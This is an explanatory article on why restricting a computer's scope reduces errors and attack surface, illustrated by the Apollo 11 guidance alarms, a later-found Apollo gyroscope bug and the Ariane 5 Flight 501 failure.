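# Narrow and General-Purpose Computers in Safety-Critical Work: How Added Scope Causes Errors and Security Failures

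## What a narrow computer is, and why narrowness should make it safer

A general-purpose computer is a machine that can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough memory and time. Laptops and phones are general-purpose computers, and so is the small processor inside most washing machines. Many of their jobs need very little of that ability. A rocket's guidance system turns sensor readings into steering commands, and a voting machine adds one to a total. These tasks are narrow, meaning that a designer can list the inputs, outputs and permitted behaviour in advance.

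A narrow computer usually becomes broader through scope creep, the gradual addition of functions, inputs or connections that its original task does not need. Each addition can be sensible by itself. On a voting machine, for example, a modem makes it quicker to report results, and a port for updates saves a technician a visit.

Engineers and security researchers have long argued that a machine restricted to its task has fewer ways to fail and gives attackers fewer ways to break in. Parts of the argument are simple arithmetic, but it is harder to determine how far it holds for real machines. The evidence comes from particular systems, from the Apollo guidance computer to language models that read people's e-mail.

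### What a designer can restrict

A designer can restrict what a computer's hardware can compute, what its installed program does, or what that program is allowed to access. A thermostat, for example, can be built as a fixed circuit that compares two voltages and switches a relay. The circuit contains no program, so nobody can change its function without rewiring it.

The designer could instead put a general-purpose chip in the box and install one short program, which is often cheaper. This thermostat behaves as narrowly as the circuit, but only while the program stays in place and works as intended. Anyone who replaces the program can use the chip as a general-purpose computer.

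A thermostat could also be one of many apps on a wall-mounted tablet. The operating system lets the app read the temperature sensor and switch the relay, and blocks it from everything else. However much unneeded code the app contains, the operating system limits the damage it can do, as long as the operating system itself works correctly.

A system can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another. A fixed circuit that opens every valve in a chemical plant does almost no computation, yet it controls equipment throughout the plant. A desktop computer can run any program, but if it is kept in a locked room with no network connection, it can affect almost nothing outside that room.

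### The argument in four steps

A narrow system has fewer behaviours, so its designers can specify all of them and its testers have fewer to check. Having fewer functions also leaves fewer places where one can disturb another. A system that accepts less outside input has fewer entry points for an attacker.

Specification comes first because an error is a departure from something. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, give this idea an exact form. They treat a system as a state machine: a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. The behaviour of a machine M, written Beh(M), is the set of all its possible runs. One machine, Intend, represents what the designers meant, and another, Actual, represents what they built. Vulnerabilities show up in the difference between the two:

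Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Errors and security failures are things a program can do but should not. For a large program, nobody can list everything it can do or everything it should do, and no general method can work out from a program's text everything it will do. Designers have a real chance of making both lists for a narrow function.

Suppose that a thermostat reads the room temperature as an 8-bit number and the owner's setting as another 8-bit number, and stores one bit for whether the heater is on. (The stored bit lets the program leave the heater alone when the temperature is close to the setting, so that it does not flick on and off.) Eight bits can take 2^8 = 256 values, so the number of different cases is

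2^8 × 2^8 × 2 = 2^17 = 131,072.

In each case the right answer is "on" or "off". A tester can write out the whole table and try every row. At a thousand rows a second this takes a little over two minutes, and afterwards the tester knows that the program gives the right answer in every case in the table.

That knowledge lasts only while the program stores nothing else. Adding one byte of memory, perhaps for a timer, multiplies the cases by 256, to about 34 million, and the test then takes nine hours. Adding four bytes instead gives 2^49 cases, and the test takes almost 18,000 years. Four kilobytes of working memory, a tiny amount today, hold 32,768 bits and so have up to 2^32,768 states, a number with 9,865 digits.

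A carefully written program with 4 KB available may reach only a few thousand of those states. But someone has to show this by reasoning about the program, because trying every case is no longer possible. Testers of larger programs sort cases into groups and try a few from each, which works as long as the cases in a group really are alike.

Combinations of functions multiply in a similar way. A product with n features that can each be turned on or off has 2^n configurations and n(n−1)/2 pairs of features that may interact.

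| Optional features | Configurations | Pairs that may interact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 435 |

Adding one feature to a product that already has twenty doubles the number of configurations and creates twenty new pairs of features. Most pairs never interact, so these counts are upper limits on how many could cause trouble, not predictions of how many will.

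When two parts do affect each other, the fault can be hard to find by examining either one alone. *Design Principles*, a textbook chapter by Bishop (2002), gives an example from sendmail, a program that delivers e-mail. Administrators wrote its settings as text, which a separate compiler turned into a file for sendmail to read. Sendmail relied on the compiler to check the values. Bishop supposes that the compiler accepts a user name, "daemon", where sendmail expects a user number. Most routines for reading numbers would find no number in that word and return 0. On a Unix system, user number 0 is root, the account with power over everything, so sendmail would deliver mail with root's authority. The compiler and sendmail could each pass their own tests. Bishop concludes that interfaces between modules deserve particular suspicion, because the modules' programmers tend to make assumptions about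 the input without writing them down.

The last step of the argument is that a narrow computer should give attackers fewer ways in. A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can send it data or influence what it does. Howard and colleagues describe it along three dimensions: the programs and data an attacker could take over or use on the way, the channels and protocols that lead to them, and the access rights attached to them. The plain thermostat has a dial and a temperature sensor, while one with a phone app also has a wireless link, an account system and a company's servers.

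Howard and colleagues also scored versions of Windows on twenty features that offer likely openings for attack, such as open network connections and active guest accounts. Windows Server 2003, with its default settings, scored far better than the versions before it. But switching on Microsoft's web server sharply increased the attack surface of the older Windows NT 4.0 and barely changed that of Server 2003. This complicates the argument for narrowness, because it suggests that the number of functions is only a rough guide to risk. The scores are also rough, since they count opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks. The three researchers, two of whom worked for Microsoft, call their method a first step.

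### Accidents and attacks

The same flaw can cause an accident or let in an attacker, but different groups of engineers have studied these two problems. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) describes separate traditions for dependability, safety and security, whose members disagree about how these properties relate. In the dependability tradition, a fault is an underlying cause, such as a design mistake or a broken component. An error is the part of the system's state that the fault has damaged, and a failure is a departure from the service that the system should deliver. An error can stay in memory for a long time before any failure follows.

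The risk of an accident depends on how often the bad case comes up. A flaw that needs five unlikely conditions at once may do no harm in the whole life of a machine, but an attacker will arrange all five. Howard and colleagues give the standard example of a program that should process any text of up to 512 characters and reject anything longer, but whose programmer forgot to check the length. Honest users may never send 513 characters, but an attacker sends a longer text with instructions hidden in it, and the program runs them. The thermostat has no equivalent flaw, because an 8-bit reading cannot be too long.

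So a restriction may help with accidents but not with attacks, or the other way round. Disconnecting a thermostat from the internet keeps out remote attackers but doesn't fix any mistakes in its program. Running three copies of a computer and taking the majority answer corrects for a random hardware fault in one of them. Rushby points out that this works only if the copies fail independently, or very nearly so. If all three run the same program, a flaw that an attacker finds in one is also in the other two.

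Some accidents are unrelated to how many functions a program has. A cosmic ray or an electrical disturbance can change a stored bit in a program that passed every test. According to Rushby, temporary faults like this are many times more common in electronic devices than permanent ones. Designers handle temporary faults by adding checks and spare components, which makes the machine larger.

### The principles and the current standard

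*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that security engineers still use. Levchenko's university course slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the original page. Saltzer and Schroeder started from the fact that attempts to break into many different general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and that nobody had a complete method for building a large one without flaws. They thought this was partly because security is a negative requirement, meaning that the system must prevent every unauthorised action, including those nobody has thought of.

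Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism is to "keep the design as simple and small as possible". This is good advice for any part of a system, but they had a special reason for applying it to the parts that control access. Somebody will probably notice if a calculation gives a wrong answer, but nobody will notice a forbidden way in during normal use, because normal users do not try to use one. People therefore have to find such mistakes by reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which they can do only if the design is small enough.

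Least privilege is the rule that each program and user gets only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces interactions between powerful programs, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Bishop applies the rule to a mail server, which needs a network port, its own settings and the right to create and change files in one delivery folder. It does not need to open any user's files. Bishop adds that most systems do not divide permissions finely enough to follow the rule exactly. On Unix, for instance, a person who makes backups as root can also delete the files.

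Least functionality is the matching rule that a system should contain and run only the functions its job requires. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists it as control CM-7 in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The current revision dates from 2020, and NIST did not change CM-7 when it updated the catalogue in August 2025.

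The control requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only "mission essential capabilities", and to prohibit or restrict the functions, ports, protocols, software and services that it has listed as unwanted. In the accompanying discussion, NIST says that running several services on one component can be convenient but increases risk, and recommends a single function per component where feasible. It also advises organisations to remove unused software and disable unused ports. To address scope creep, a supplementary control calls for regular reviews to find functions that are no longer necessary, especially during a change of technology, when an old protocol and its replacement may have to run side by side temporarily.

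Under another supplement, organisations block all software except the programs on an approved list. Saltzer and Schroeder had already given the reason for this approach. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let in someone who should not have access, which may go unnoticed.

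Under CM-7, NIST lets each organisation write its own list of essential capabilities, so one that defines its mission broadly can comply while running almost anything. CM-7 and least privilege both allow a general-purpose computer and try to limit what happens on it, without changing what the chip can compute.

### The parts that have to work

Limits of that kind are only as reliable as whatever enforces them. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must all work correctly for a system to be secure. On the tablet, it includes the part of the operating system that keeps the apps apart. It does not include the thermostat app, because if that app goes wrong, the house may get cold but the owner's bank details stay safe.

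The idea came from American military research in the 1970s. A 1972 study for the US Air Force set three conditions for the mechanism that checks each request for access: it should be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. An ordinary operating system has trouble meeting the last condition because its trusted computing base can include most or all of its code. A fifty-line thermostat program running on it depends on all that code too.

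Neumann (2017), in *Fundamental Trustworthiness Principles*, therefore lists minimising what must be trustworthy as a separate principle. Trustworthiness is expensive to build and check, so designers should put it where the system needs it most. Neumann also warns of compromise "from below", in which an attacker attacks a program through the operating system, or the operating system through quirks of the hardware.

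### Moving the difficulty elsewhere

The main objection to the case for narrowness is that simplifying a system can move the difficulty elsewhere instead of removing it. A thermostat with no timer is easier to test than one with a timer, but somebody then has to get up early on winter mornings to turn on the heating, and will sometimes forget. If ten narrow computers replace one broad one, each is easy to check, but there are up to 45 links between them. Neumann observes that nobody can judge the safety or security of a whole system by examining its components one at a time. Neumann favours economy of mechanism, but argues that designers should manage intrinsic complexity instead of trying to avoid it by "pretending to practice 'simplicity'".

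Simplicity can also directly reduce safety. Rushby considers systems that must survive several kinds of hardware fault. A separate recovery mechanism for each kind makes the design complex, and complexity is a major source of design faults. A single mechanism built for the worst kind of fault is simpler, but it uses up spare parts faster. With four copies of a computer, the single mechanism survives one fault of any kind but fails if two copies stop. A design that handles only stopped copies survives three stopping, but fails if even one sends out conflicting answers.

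It is sometimes right to move complexity from one part of a system to another. Neumann describes CHERI, a research processor with a small set of extra instructions that keep each piece of software within its own permissions. The hardware becomes more complicated so that everything running on it can be less dangerous, and the added part is small enough for formal analysis. When a designer removes a function, it therefore matters who or what takes over the work, and whether anyone can check it there. The cases from Apollo onwards test the argument on this point.

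## The Apollo guidance computer and the alarms of the first Moon landing

Each Apollo mission that landed on the Moon carried two identical guidance computers, one in the command module, which stayed in orbit, and one in the lunar module, which landed. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory designed and programmed both. Eyles (2004), who wrote much of the landing software, describes the machine in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*. Each computer weighed 70 pounds, used about 55 watts and contained 5,600 logic gates, all of one type. It took about 23 millionths of a second to add two numbers.

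The program sat in fixed memory, which the computer could read but not change. Factory workers made this memory by running copper wire through tiny magnetic cores to store a 1 and past them to store a 0. *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (Adler, 1998) gives its size as 36,864 words of 15 bits each. The computer also had 2,048 words of erasable memory for data.

The Apollo guidance computer was a general-purpose computer, but its fixed memory and single job made it narrow. The command module and the lander carried the same computer with different programs, each woven into its memory, and nobody could replace a program in flight. Because the programs were fixed and nobody was trying to break into the lunar module, the case provides evidence about accidents but little about attacks.

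The restriction was not complete, because the computer could also run instructions from erasable memory, which the crew could change from a keyboard. On Apollo 14, a faulty abort switch was sending a false signal that could have ended the landing. Eyles worked out how to change a few stored values so that the program would ignore the switch, and the crew entered the changes in 61 keystrokes. This repair was possible only because they could change the erasable memory.

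### How the computer shared its time

During a landing, one processor had to navigate, steer, control the engine, read the landing radar, update the display and respond to the keyboard. Hal Laning, who designed the operating system in the mid-1960s, divided most of this work into jobs and gave each job a priority. A program called the Executive always ran the waiting job with the highest priority. If a more urgent job arrived, the Executive suspended the current one and returned to it later.

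A suspended job needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, so the Executive gave every job a "core set" of 12 words of erasable memory, which the job held until it finished. Jobs that calculated with vectors and matrices also needed a "VAC area" (short for vector accumulator) of 43 words. The lunar module's computer had eight core sets and five VAC areas, so at most eight jobs could be in progress at once, and at most five of them could have a VAC area.

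The longest job was SERVICER. It updated the lander's position and velocity, worked out the steering, sent commands to the engine and autopilot, and finally updated the display. Every two seconds, a clock-driven routine read the accelerometers and called the Executive to start a new SERVICER, whether or not the previous one had finished.

About a year before Apollo 11, the programmers received a demanding new requirement. The computer had to be able to go off and on again in the middle of a landing without interrupting it. Their solution was restart protection, in which each important job registered waypoints as it ran and resumed from the latest one after a restart. Eyles illustrates this with a program that adds 1 to a number X:

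NEW_X = X + 1  
register waypoint  
X = NEW_X

If X starts at 5 and the computer restarts just after the last line, it goes back to the waypoint and copies 6 into X again, which changes nothing. Without the waypoint, it would also repeat the addition, and X would become 7.

A restart also emptied the job queue. If several copies of a job were waiting, the computer restored only the newest, and it dropped any job that the programmers had not protected. Engineers at the laboratory tested this by pressing a restart button at random during simulated landings, which continued normally.

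The programmers had mainly been thinking of hardware trouble, such as a brief loss of power. But the software could also trigger a restart when it could not continue. The Executive did this with alarm code 1202 if it ran out of core sets and code 1201 if it ran out of VAC areas.

### An input that the landing did not need

On 20 July 1969, Apollo 11's computer raised five of these alarms in less than five minutes. The trouble came from the computer's connection to the rendezvous radar, which the lander needed to find the command module after leaving the Moon. According to Eyles, the radar was on during the descent only so that it would be warm if the crew had to abort. They had set its switch to a position that kept the antenna from moving needlessly. In that position the computer did not control the radar and had no use for its readings.

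An electronic unit between the radar and the computer nevertheless kept trying to turn the antenna's two angles into numbers. It was comparing signals from two power supplies that did not match, so it could not settle on an angle. Instead it sent the computer a stream of pulses, at up to 6,400 a second for each angle. Every pulse made the computer add 1 to a counter or subtract 1 from it, which took one memory cycle of 11.72 millionths of a second. In the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter to NASA two weeks after the landing, George Cherry calculated the time lost in each second:

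2 × 6,400 × 0.00001172 = 0.15 seconds.

That is 15% of the computer's time. However, the pulses slowed down whenever the count changed direction. After tests at Grumman, which built the lunar module, Tillman (1969) allowed for this in *Simulating the RR-CDU Interface* and arrived at 13%. The switch position was enough to start the pulses, even if the radar was off.

The laboratory had required the landing software to tolerate losing about 10% of the computer's time to an unknown source. Eyles gives the time left over at different stages of the descent. P63 was the braking phase, and in P64 the lander tilted forward so that the crew could see the landing site.

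| Stage | Spare time | With about 13% lost |
|---|---|---|
| P63, before the landing radar found the surface | over 15% | The work fitted |
| P63, using the landing radar | about 13% | The work barely fitted |
| P63, with an extra altitude display | 10% or less | Two 1202 alarms |
| P64, with no extra display | under 10% | One 1201 and two 1202 alarms |

When the work took too long, a new copy of SERVICER started before the old one had finished. The old copy kept its core set and VAC area, and the new one took another of each. After this had happened several times, no storage was left, and the Executive restarted the computer. Cherry's letter shows that duplicate jobs must have been responsible. Only three kinds of job in the landing used a VAC area, so the computer could not have run out of its five areas without duplicates.

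In P63 the restarts ended the overload. Each of the two alarms came about twelve seconds after Buzz Aldrin asked for a display comparing the landing radar's altitude measurement with the computer's own estimate. Each restart cleared the unfinished SERVICERs and also removed the display, which the programmers had not protected against restarts. The remaining work took roughly all the time available, and the computer kept up. Aldrin noticed the pattern during the descent and told Houston that the alarm "appears to come up when we have a 1668 up", referring to the display by its code.

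The restarts could not fix the overload in P64, the phase in which the crew could choose a different landing site. The calculations for this were part of the protected work, so a restart cleared the backlog but brought back all of the load, and another backlog began to form. Three alarms came within about 40 seconds. Tillman, who reproduced the alarms in a simulator, thought that the restarts still helped a little by discarding some of the work, as if SERVICER occasionally had more than two seconds.

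The alarms ended when Neil Armstrong took manual control of the lander's attitude and then switched to a semi-manual phase, P66, which left the computer with less to do. By then, the alarms had taken up much of the crew's attention. Armstrong said afterwards that the crew had looked mostly inside the cockpit during this period, instead of studying the landing site as they normally would have.

### What the computer dropped

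In many popular accounts, the overloaded computer saved the landing by dropping its low-priority work. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* describes it as "dropping unnecessary programs". Some of the people involved remember it in a similar way. Martin (1994), who had been a deputy director in the group responsible for the software, writes in *Apollo 11* that the lowest-priority jobs fell off the queue.

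This cannot be right, because SERVICER, the job that contained the landing guidance, had the lowest priority. Cherry's table gives SERVICER a priority of 20, compared with 30 for handling a keystroke and 32 for reading the landing radar. Priority determined which job ran first, and short jobs had high priorities so that they did not have to wait behind a long one. Mike Stewart, who led the restoration of a surviving guidance computer, points out in a reply to henrygarner's *We found an undocumented bug in the Apollo 11 guidance computer code* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, that if the computer had shed its lowest-priority job, it would have shed the landing guidance.

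Cherry explained in 1969 that if the Executive had chosen which jobs to kill, it might have ignored "a low-priority but nonetheless crucial job". The choice depended instead on which jobs the programmers had protected. In P63, the altitude display disappeared while guidance stayed, even though the display had a higher priority. The computer could therefore fall back on its essential functions only because people had decided beforehand what those were. Cherry acknowledged that a programmer might forget to protect a crucial job.

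### Phase or voltage

Engineers are still working out exactly why the two power supplies, which both alternated 800 times a second, disrupted the electronics. According to Eyles, the document defining the connection required the supplies to have the same frequency but not to be in step. One could therefore lag behind the other by any amount, depending on when someone turned on the computer, and Apollo 11 happened to get one of the worst offsets.

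Stewart's recent experiments on original Apollo hardware point to a difference in voltage. In a Hackaday chat, members of the restoration team explained that the electronics normally received 28 volts, but only 15 volts when the radar switch selected the other supply. Eyles describes both supplies as 28-volt, but Cherry's 1969 letter had already mentioned the 15-volt signal. Stewart calls the tests initial, but they are strong evidence. *A bug on the dark side of the Moon* (Garner, 2026) reports that they reproduced the oscillation seen in Apollo 11's telemetry without any phase difference.

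The stream of pulses is the same under both explanations, so the account of the overload holds whichever is correct. Under both, the original mistake was in the interface between two pieces of equipment.

### The unneeded input and the flexible scheduler

The alarms support the argument for narrowness in one respect, because a computer that ignored the rendezvous radar during the descent would not have had them. The programmers fixed the problem this way, adding a software check so that the computer held the electronics at zero and stopped the pulses whenever it was not in charge of the radar. NIST's advice to disable unused ports follows the same idea, although narrowing the system on Apollo took extra code.

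The radar connection would be harder to call scope creep. The lander needed it for the return to orbit, and keeping the radar warm was a precaution in case of an abort. The mistake was leaving the connection active in a phase that did not use it, and no one person knew enough to see the danger. George Silver, an engineer at the laboratory, had seen the stray pulses while testing an earlier lunar module. Someone documented the fault, but nobody corrected it. Other people knew what a 15% loss of time would do to the landing software, but in Cherry's words, these groups "never got together on the subject".

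The simulators did not expose the problem because, as Martin later learned, the radar switch in the astronauts' training equipment was not connected to a real computer. Bishop's warning about interfaces fits this case, since the radar electronics and the landing software could each work as intended until someone connected them.

The way the computer coped with the overload counts against always preferring the simpler design. The main alternative to Laning's Executive was what Eyles calls a "boxcar" scheduler, which divides time into fixed slots and assigns each piece of work to a slot. Its behaviour is easier to predict than that of Laning's design, with which, as Eyles acknowledges, nobody could say in advance exactly what would run when. But a boxcar scheduler fails completely as soon as one function overruns its slot. It also makes programmers divide their work into arbitrary pieces, which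 they may have to redo whenever a function changes.

Eyles helped to write the software that this comparison favours, and nobody flew the same landing with both designs. A boxcar scheduler with much longer gaps between its functions might have worked. But the computer had at most 10% of its time to spare during the alarms and was losing about 13%. With the same work and margin, at least one function would have overrun its slot in every cycle.

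The flexible design did not make the landing safe at every load. In a Hackaday chat, the restoration team said that only a narrow range of loads in simulated landings produces the alarms without crashing the lander, and concluded that Apollo 11 had been lucky. In Tillman's simulation, an alarm also occurred in P66, the phase that gave Armstrong relief from the alarms. Allan Klumpp, who designed the landing guidance equations, later found that if the load rose and then fell, an old SERVICER could resume before a restart removed it and send the autopilot outdated steering commands. For Apollo 13, Klumpp changed the program so that it could skip a whole SERVICER when it fell behind.

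The fixed two-second cycle, the most rigid part of the design, was the part that failed. In November 1968, Eyles and Peter Adler had proposed replacing it with a cycle that could lengthen when the computer was busy. Tillman records that their request was rejected on 21 January 1969, six months before the landing. Eyles later got the variable cycle working in a test version of the software, where it withstood very large losses of processing time.

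The version with a varying cycle never flew, because few missions remained and the board that controlled the software did not want major changes to the landing program. Cherry had also warned that a varying cycle would make it harder to verify that the guidance was stable. The programmers kept the fixed cycle, which was easier to analyse but tolerated less overload.

### Errors in a small program

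The whole program fitted in a printed listing about six inches thick and was tiny compared with later flight software. Eyles recalls that when the programmers had a bug, they always knew the answer was somewhere in the listing, though it could be very hard to find. Virtual AGC, an archive of Apollo software documents, lists dozens of reports of errors in the lunar module program from 1968 and 1969 alone. One, written by Klumpp in January 1969, describes a case in which the program would set up its coordinates backwards and the lander would turn upside down and crash.

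Some errors arose because the computer was so small. It had only 2,048 words of erasable memory, so the programmers had to use the same location for different purposes at different times. Adler thinks that some locations had seven uses, and describes how much testing it took to make sure that no two programs used one at the same moment. Larson (1970), in *Luminary 1D Program Notes*, warns crews not to run the rendezvous program before starting the descent. The rendezvous program stored a distance in a location that the landing software used to set how much weight to give radar data, and the result would be bad navigation. Too little memory can therefore make unrelated functions interfere with each other, even though the argument for narrowness assumes that fewer functions mean fewer interactions.

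Other errors were in the specification. The throttle program had to allow for the delay between a command to the engine and the change in thrust, which the official document gave as 0.3 seconds. Eyles allowed for only 0.2 seconds, because that seemed enough in simulations. The engine's makers had improved the engine, and the true delay was about 0.075 seconds, but nobody had updated the document. As a result, the throttle on Apollo 11 was barely stable.

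Klumpp later showed that the official figure would have been worse, because the engine would have swung rapidly between its lowest and highest thrust. Eyles believes that the crew would have had to abort. If this is right, a program that matched its specification exactly would have prevented the first Moon landing. Eyles has invited somebody with no personal stake to check the mathematics. A narrow function is easier to specify in full, but that is little protection if a number in the specification is wrong.

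The software also had a more ordinary bug, which remained for several flights. The computer used a marker called LGYRO to reserve the gyroscopes while it adjusted them, so that two routines could not adjust them at once. Each routine set the marker when it began and cleared it when it finished. But if the crew "caged" the guidance platform during an adjustment, which meant clamping it to protect the gyroscopes, the routine exited without clearing the marker. Later jobs that needed the gyroscopes would then wait, even though nothing was using them.

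Garner, who works at the software company Juxt, rediscovered this error in April 2026 with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Allium, a language for describing how software should behave. They condensed 130,000 lines of Apollo code into 12,500 lines of specifications, including a rule that whatever reserves the gyroscopes must eventually release them. Claude then followed every path the program could take after setting the marker and found the one that never cleared it because two instructions were missing.

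Garner at first presented this as a bug that everyone had missed, and imagined it stranding Michael Collins, the command module's pilot, behind the Moon with a computer that failed to align its platform and gave no warning. Stewart and another Apollo software expert, Ron Burkey, corrected the account, and Garner revised it the next day. Testers had found the error before Apollo 14, and the programmers fixed it between Apollo 14 and 15. Larson had already warned in notes from July 1970 that caging the platform during an adjustment could cause repeated alarms, and had given the keystrokes for recovering.

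The imagined emergency could not have happened as Garner first described it, because starting the alignment program again would have cleared the marker. In the rare cases where the marker stayed set, jobs waiting for the gyroscopes would pile up until the computer ran out of core sets. It would then restart with a later version of the 1202 alarm.

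## Ariane 5 Flight 501: a function left running after it was needed

On the first flight of Ariane 5, a new rocket for the European Space Agency (ESA), a calculation that the flight did not need stopped the guidance equipment altogether. The unneeded input during the Apollo 11 landing had taken up the computer's time. Ariane 5 took off from Kourou, in French Guiana, on 4 June 1996, with four scientific satellites and no crew. It swerved and broke up about half a minute later. ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996) estimated the cost at 288 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro.

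The cause is unusually well established. Searchers recovered both guidance units near the launch pad, and investigators read the record of the failure from the units' memory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), compared this record with the program's code, and simulations using the real flight data reproduced the same chain of events.

### How the rocket lost its guidance

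Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference unit, a box containing laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. The unit sent its results to the rocket's main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup.

Before launch, each unit had to work out which way was up and which way was north. This process, called alignment, uses gravity and the Earth's rotation, and assumes that the rocket is standing still. After lift-off it produces nonsense, because it treats the rocket's real movement as errors in the sensors. But the alignment function ran for a fixed 50 seconds from the moment the unit entered flight mode, 3 seconds before the command to ignite the main engine. Lift-off came about 7 seconds after that command, so the time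 left to run in the air was

50 − 3 − 7 = 40 seconds.

One result of the function was the horizontal bias, which measured how precise the alignment was and depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program calculated this value as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a much smaller range and cannot exceed 32,767. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the value in the backup unit went over this limit. The conversion failed and raised an exception, a signal that the processor cannot carry out an instruction.

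The specification required the unit to respond to every exception by reporting a failure, saving a record of the circumstances and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did this first, and the active unit followed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, within one 72-millisecond data cycle.

The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, the force of the air pulled the boosters away, and the self-destruct system went off as intended. The alignment function would have stopped by itself ten seconds later.

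### An old requirement for a late hold

The 50 seconds came from earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the units entered flight mode 9 seconds before ignition, and 5 seconds before ignition the rocket began operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two points, they could resume it quickly, but only if the units were still aligned. A normal alignment took 45 minutes or more, which could use up a short launch window. The engineers therefore kept alignment running long enough for the ground equipment to take back control. Ariane 4 used this feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

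Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and could not use the feature. The project kept it "for commonality reasons", which the inquiry board took to mean that nobody wanted to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, considers this reluctance well founded, because people often introduce errors when they change software, especially software that somebody else wrote. But Leveson also questions whether Ariane 4 should have had the feature, since it complicated the software to avoid an occasional delay.

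Even on Ariane 4, the quick restart feature was no reason to keep aligning in flight, because nobody can hold a countdown after lift-off. The programmers could have kept the feature and stopped the alignment at lift-off.

*Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) summarises further details that Colin O'Halloran, a member of the board, published in 2005. The original Ariane 4 unit had mechanical gyroscopes. When engineers replaced these with laser gyroscopes, they rewrote the software in another programming language, Ada, but kept the old requirements. The step that overflowed made little sense for laser gyroscopes, and the board's best guess was that it had served the mechanical ones. If so, even the later Ariane 4 rockets did not need it.

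O'Halloran also cautioned that when the engineers wrote the requirements, they may not have been able to tell that Ariane 5 would not need a quick restart, since that may have depended on later design decisions. The function stayed the same while the reasons for it disappeared, so this was not ordinary scope creep.

### Four guards for seven variables

The programmers knew that conversions like this one could fail. They examined every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They guarded four of them against values that were too large, but left the other three unguarded because the project aimed to use no more than 80% of the unit's processing capacity.

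The project partners reasoned that the other three values, including the horizontal bias, were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, point out that this analysis was correct for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 took a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the inquiry board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unguarded variables.

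O'Halloran later gave a slightly different account of the decision. In an interview for Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020), he recalled that the programmers had first included a guard and then removed it to reduce the load. In both accounts, limited computing capacity made them choose what to check. Apollo's programmers had faced a similar difficulty when they reused the same memory locations for different purposes.

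### What else would have prevented the loss

The board's first recommendation was to switch off alignment immediately after lift-off. The recommendation also included a general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". This rule resembles NIST's later control on least functionality, but it applies to each phase of a mission, so it covers functions that are essential on the launch pad but no longer needed a minute later.

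The rule would have saved Flight 501, but so would several other changes. The simplest was a guard that replaced any value above 32,767 with 32,767. The stored horizontal bias would have been wrong, but that would not have mattered, because alignment served no purpose in flight. However, a guard on one variable protects only that variable, and the engineers had analysed this one and decided it did not need one.

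The units could also have kept working after the exception, but they were designed to shut down. Shutting down is reasonable when a component breaks, because a healthy backup can take over. The inquiry board traced the policy to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The software error affected both units, so the policy shut down two pieces of healthy equipment. Unlike Apollo's computer, they could not restart in flight, because recalculating the rocket's orientation was too difficult.

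The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that an exception stop only the task in which it occurs, where possible. If only the alignment task had stopped, the unit could have kept measuring the rocket's orientation. Unlike the rule about unneeded functions, these changes also help when a necessary function raises an exception. However, a unit with a broken gyroscope might keep sending false measurements, so the main computer would need a way to recognise them.

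A realistic test would have found the problem before launch. The manufacturer had tested the unit for harsh environmental conditions, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have put it on a turntable and fed it artificial accelerometer signals simulating the planned flight. The project also simulated many complete flights, but with software models in place of the two inertial units.

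The project originally planned to connect the real units. It dropped this plan in 1992, partly because the units were supposed to have already passed their own tests, and partly because the test electronics could not reproduce their measurements precisely enough. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought a less precise test of the whole system would have been better than leaving the units out.

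Leveson warns that after an accident it is always easy to think of a test that would have caught the error, but much harder to show that anyone would have chosen it beforehand. That warning applies less to Flight 501, because the missing test would have covered the rocket's planned flight rather than a rare combination of faults.

Switching off alignment would have required less knowledge than these alternatives. Engineers would only have needed to notice that the function was no longer needed, without knowing about the overflow or calculating how large the horizontal bias might become. But the same overflow in a function that the flight did need would still have shut down both units.

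ESA therefore planned several corrections. Its *Ariane 501* (1996) lists switching off alignment after lift-off, preventing the processor from shutting down, and simulating real trajectories on the units' electronics. BTW Media reports that ESA also removed other functions that the units did not use in flight.

### Le Lann's objection

The board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the unit's software. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Gérard Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, argues that the failure was one of system engineering, not software. System engineering is the work of turning a customer's needs and the facts about the environment into a complete specification for each part. Programmers start from that specification and cannot be expected to guess what it leaves out.

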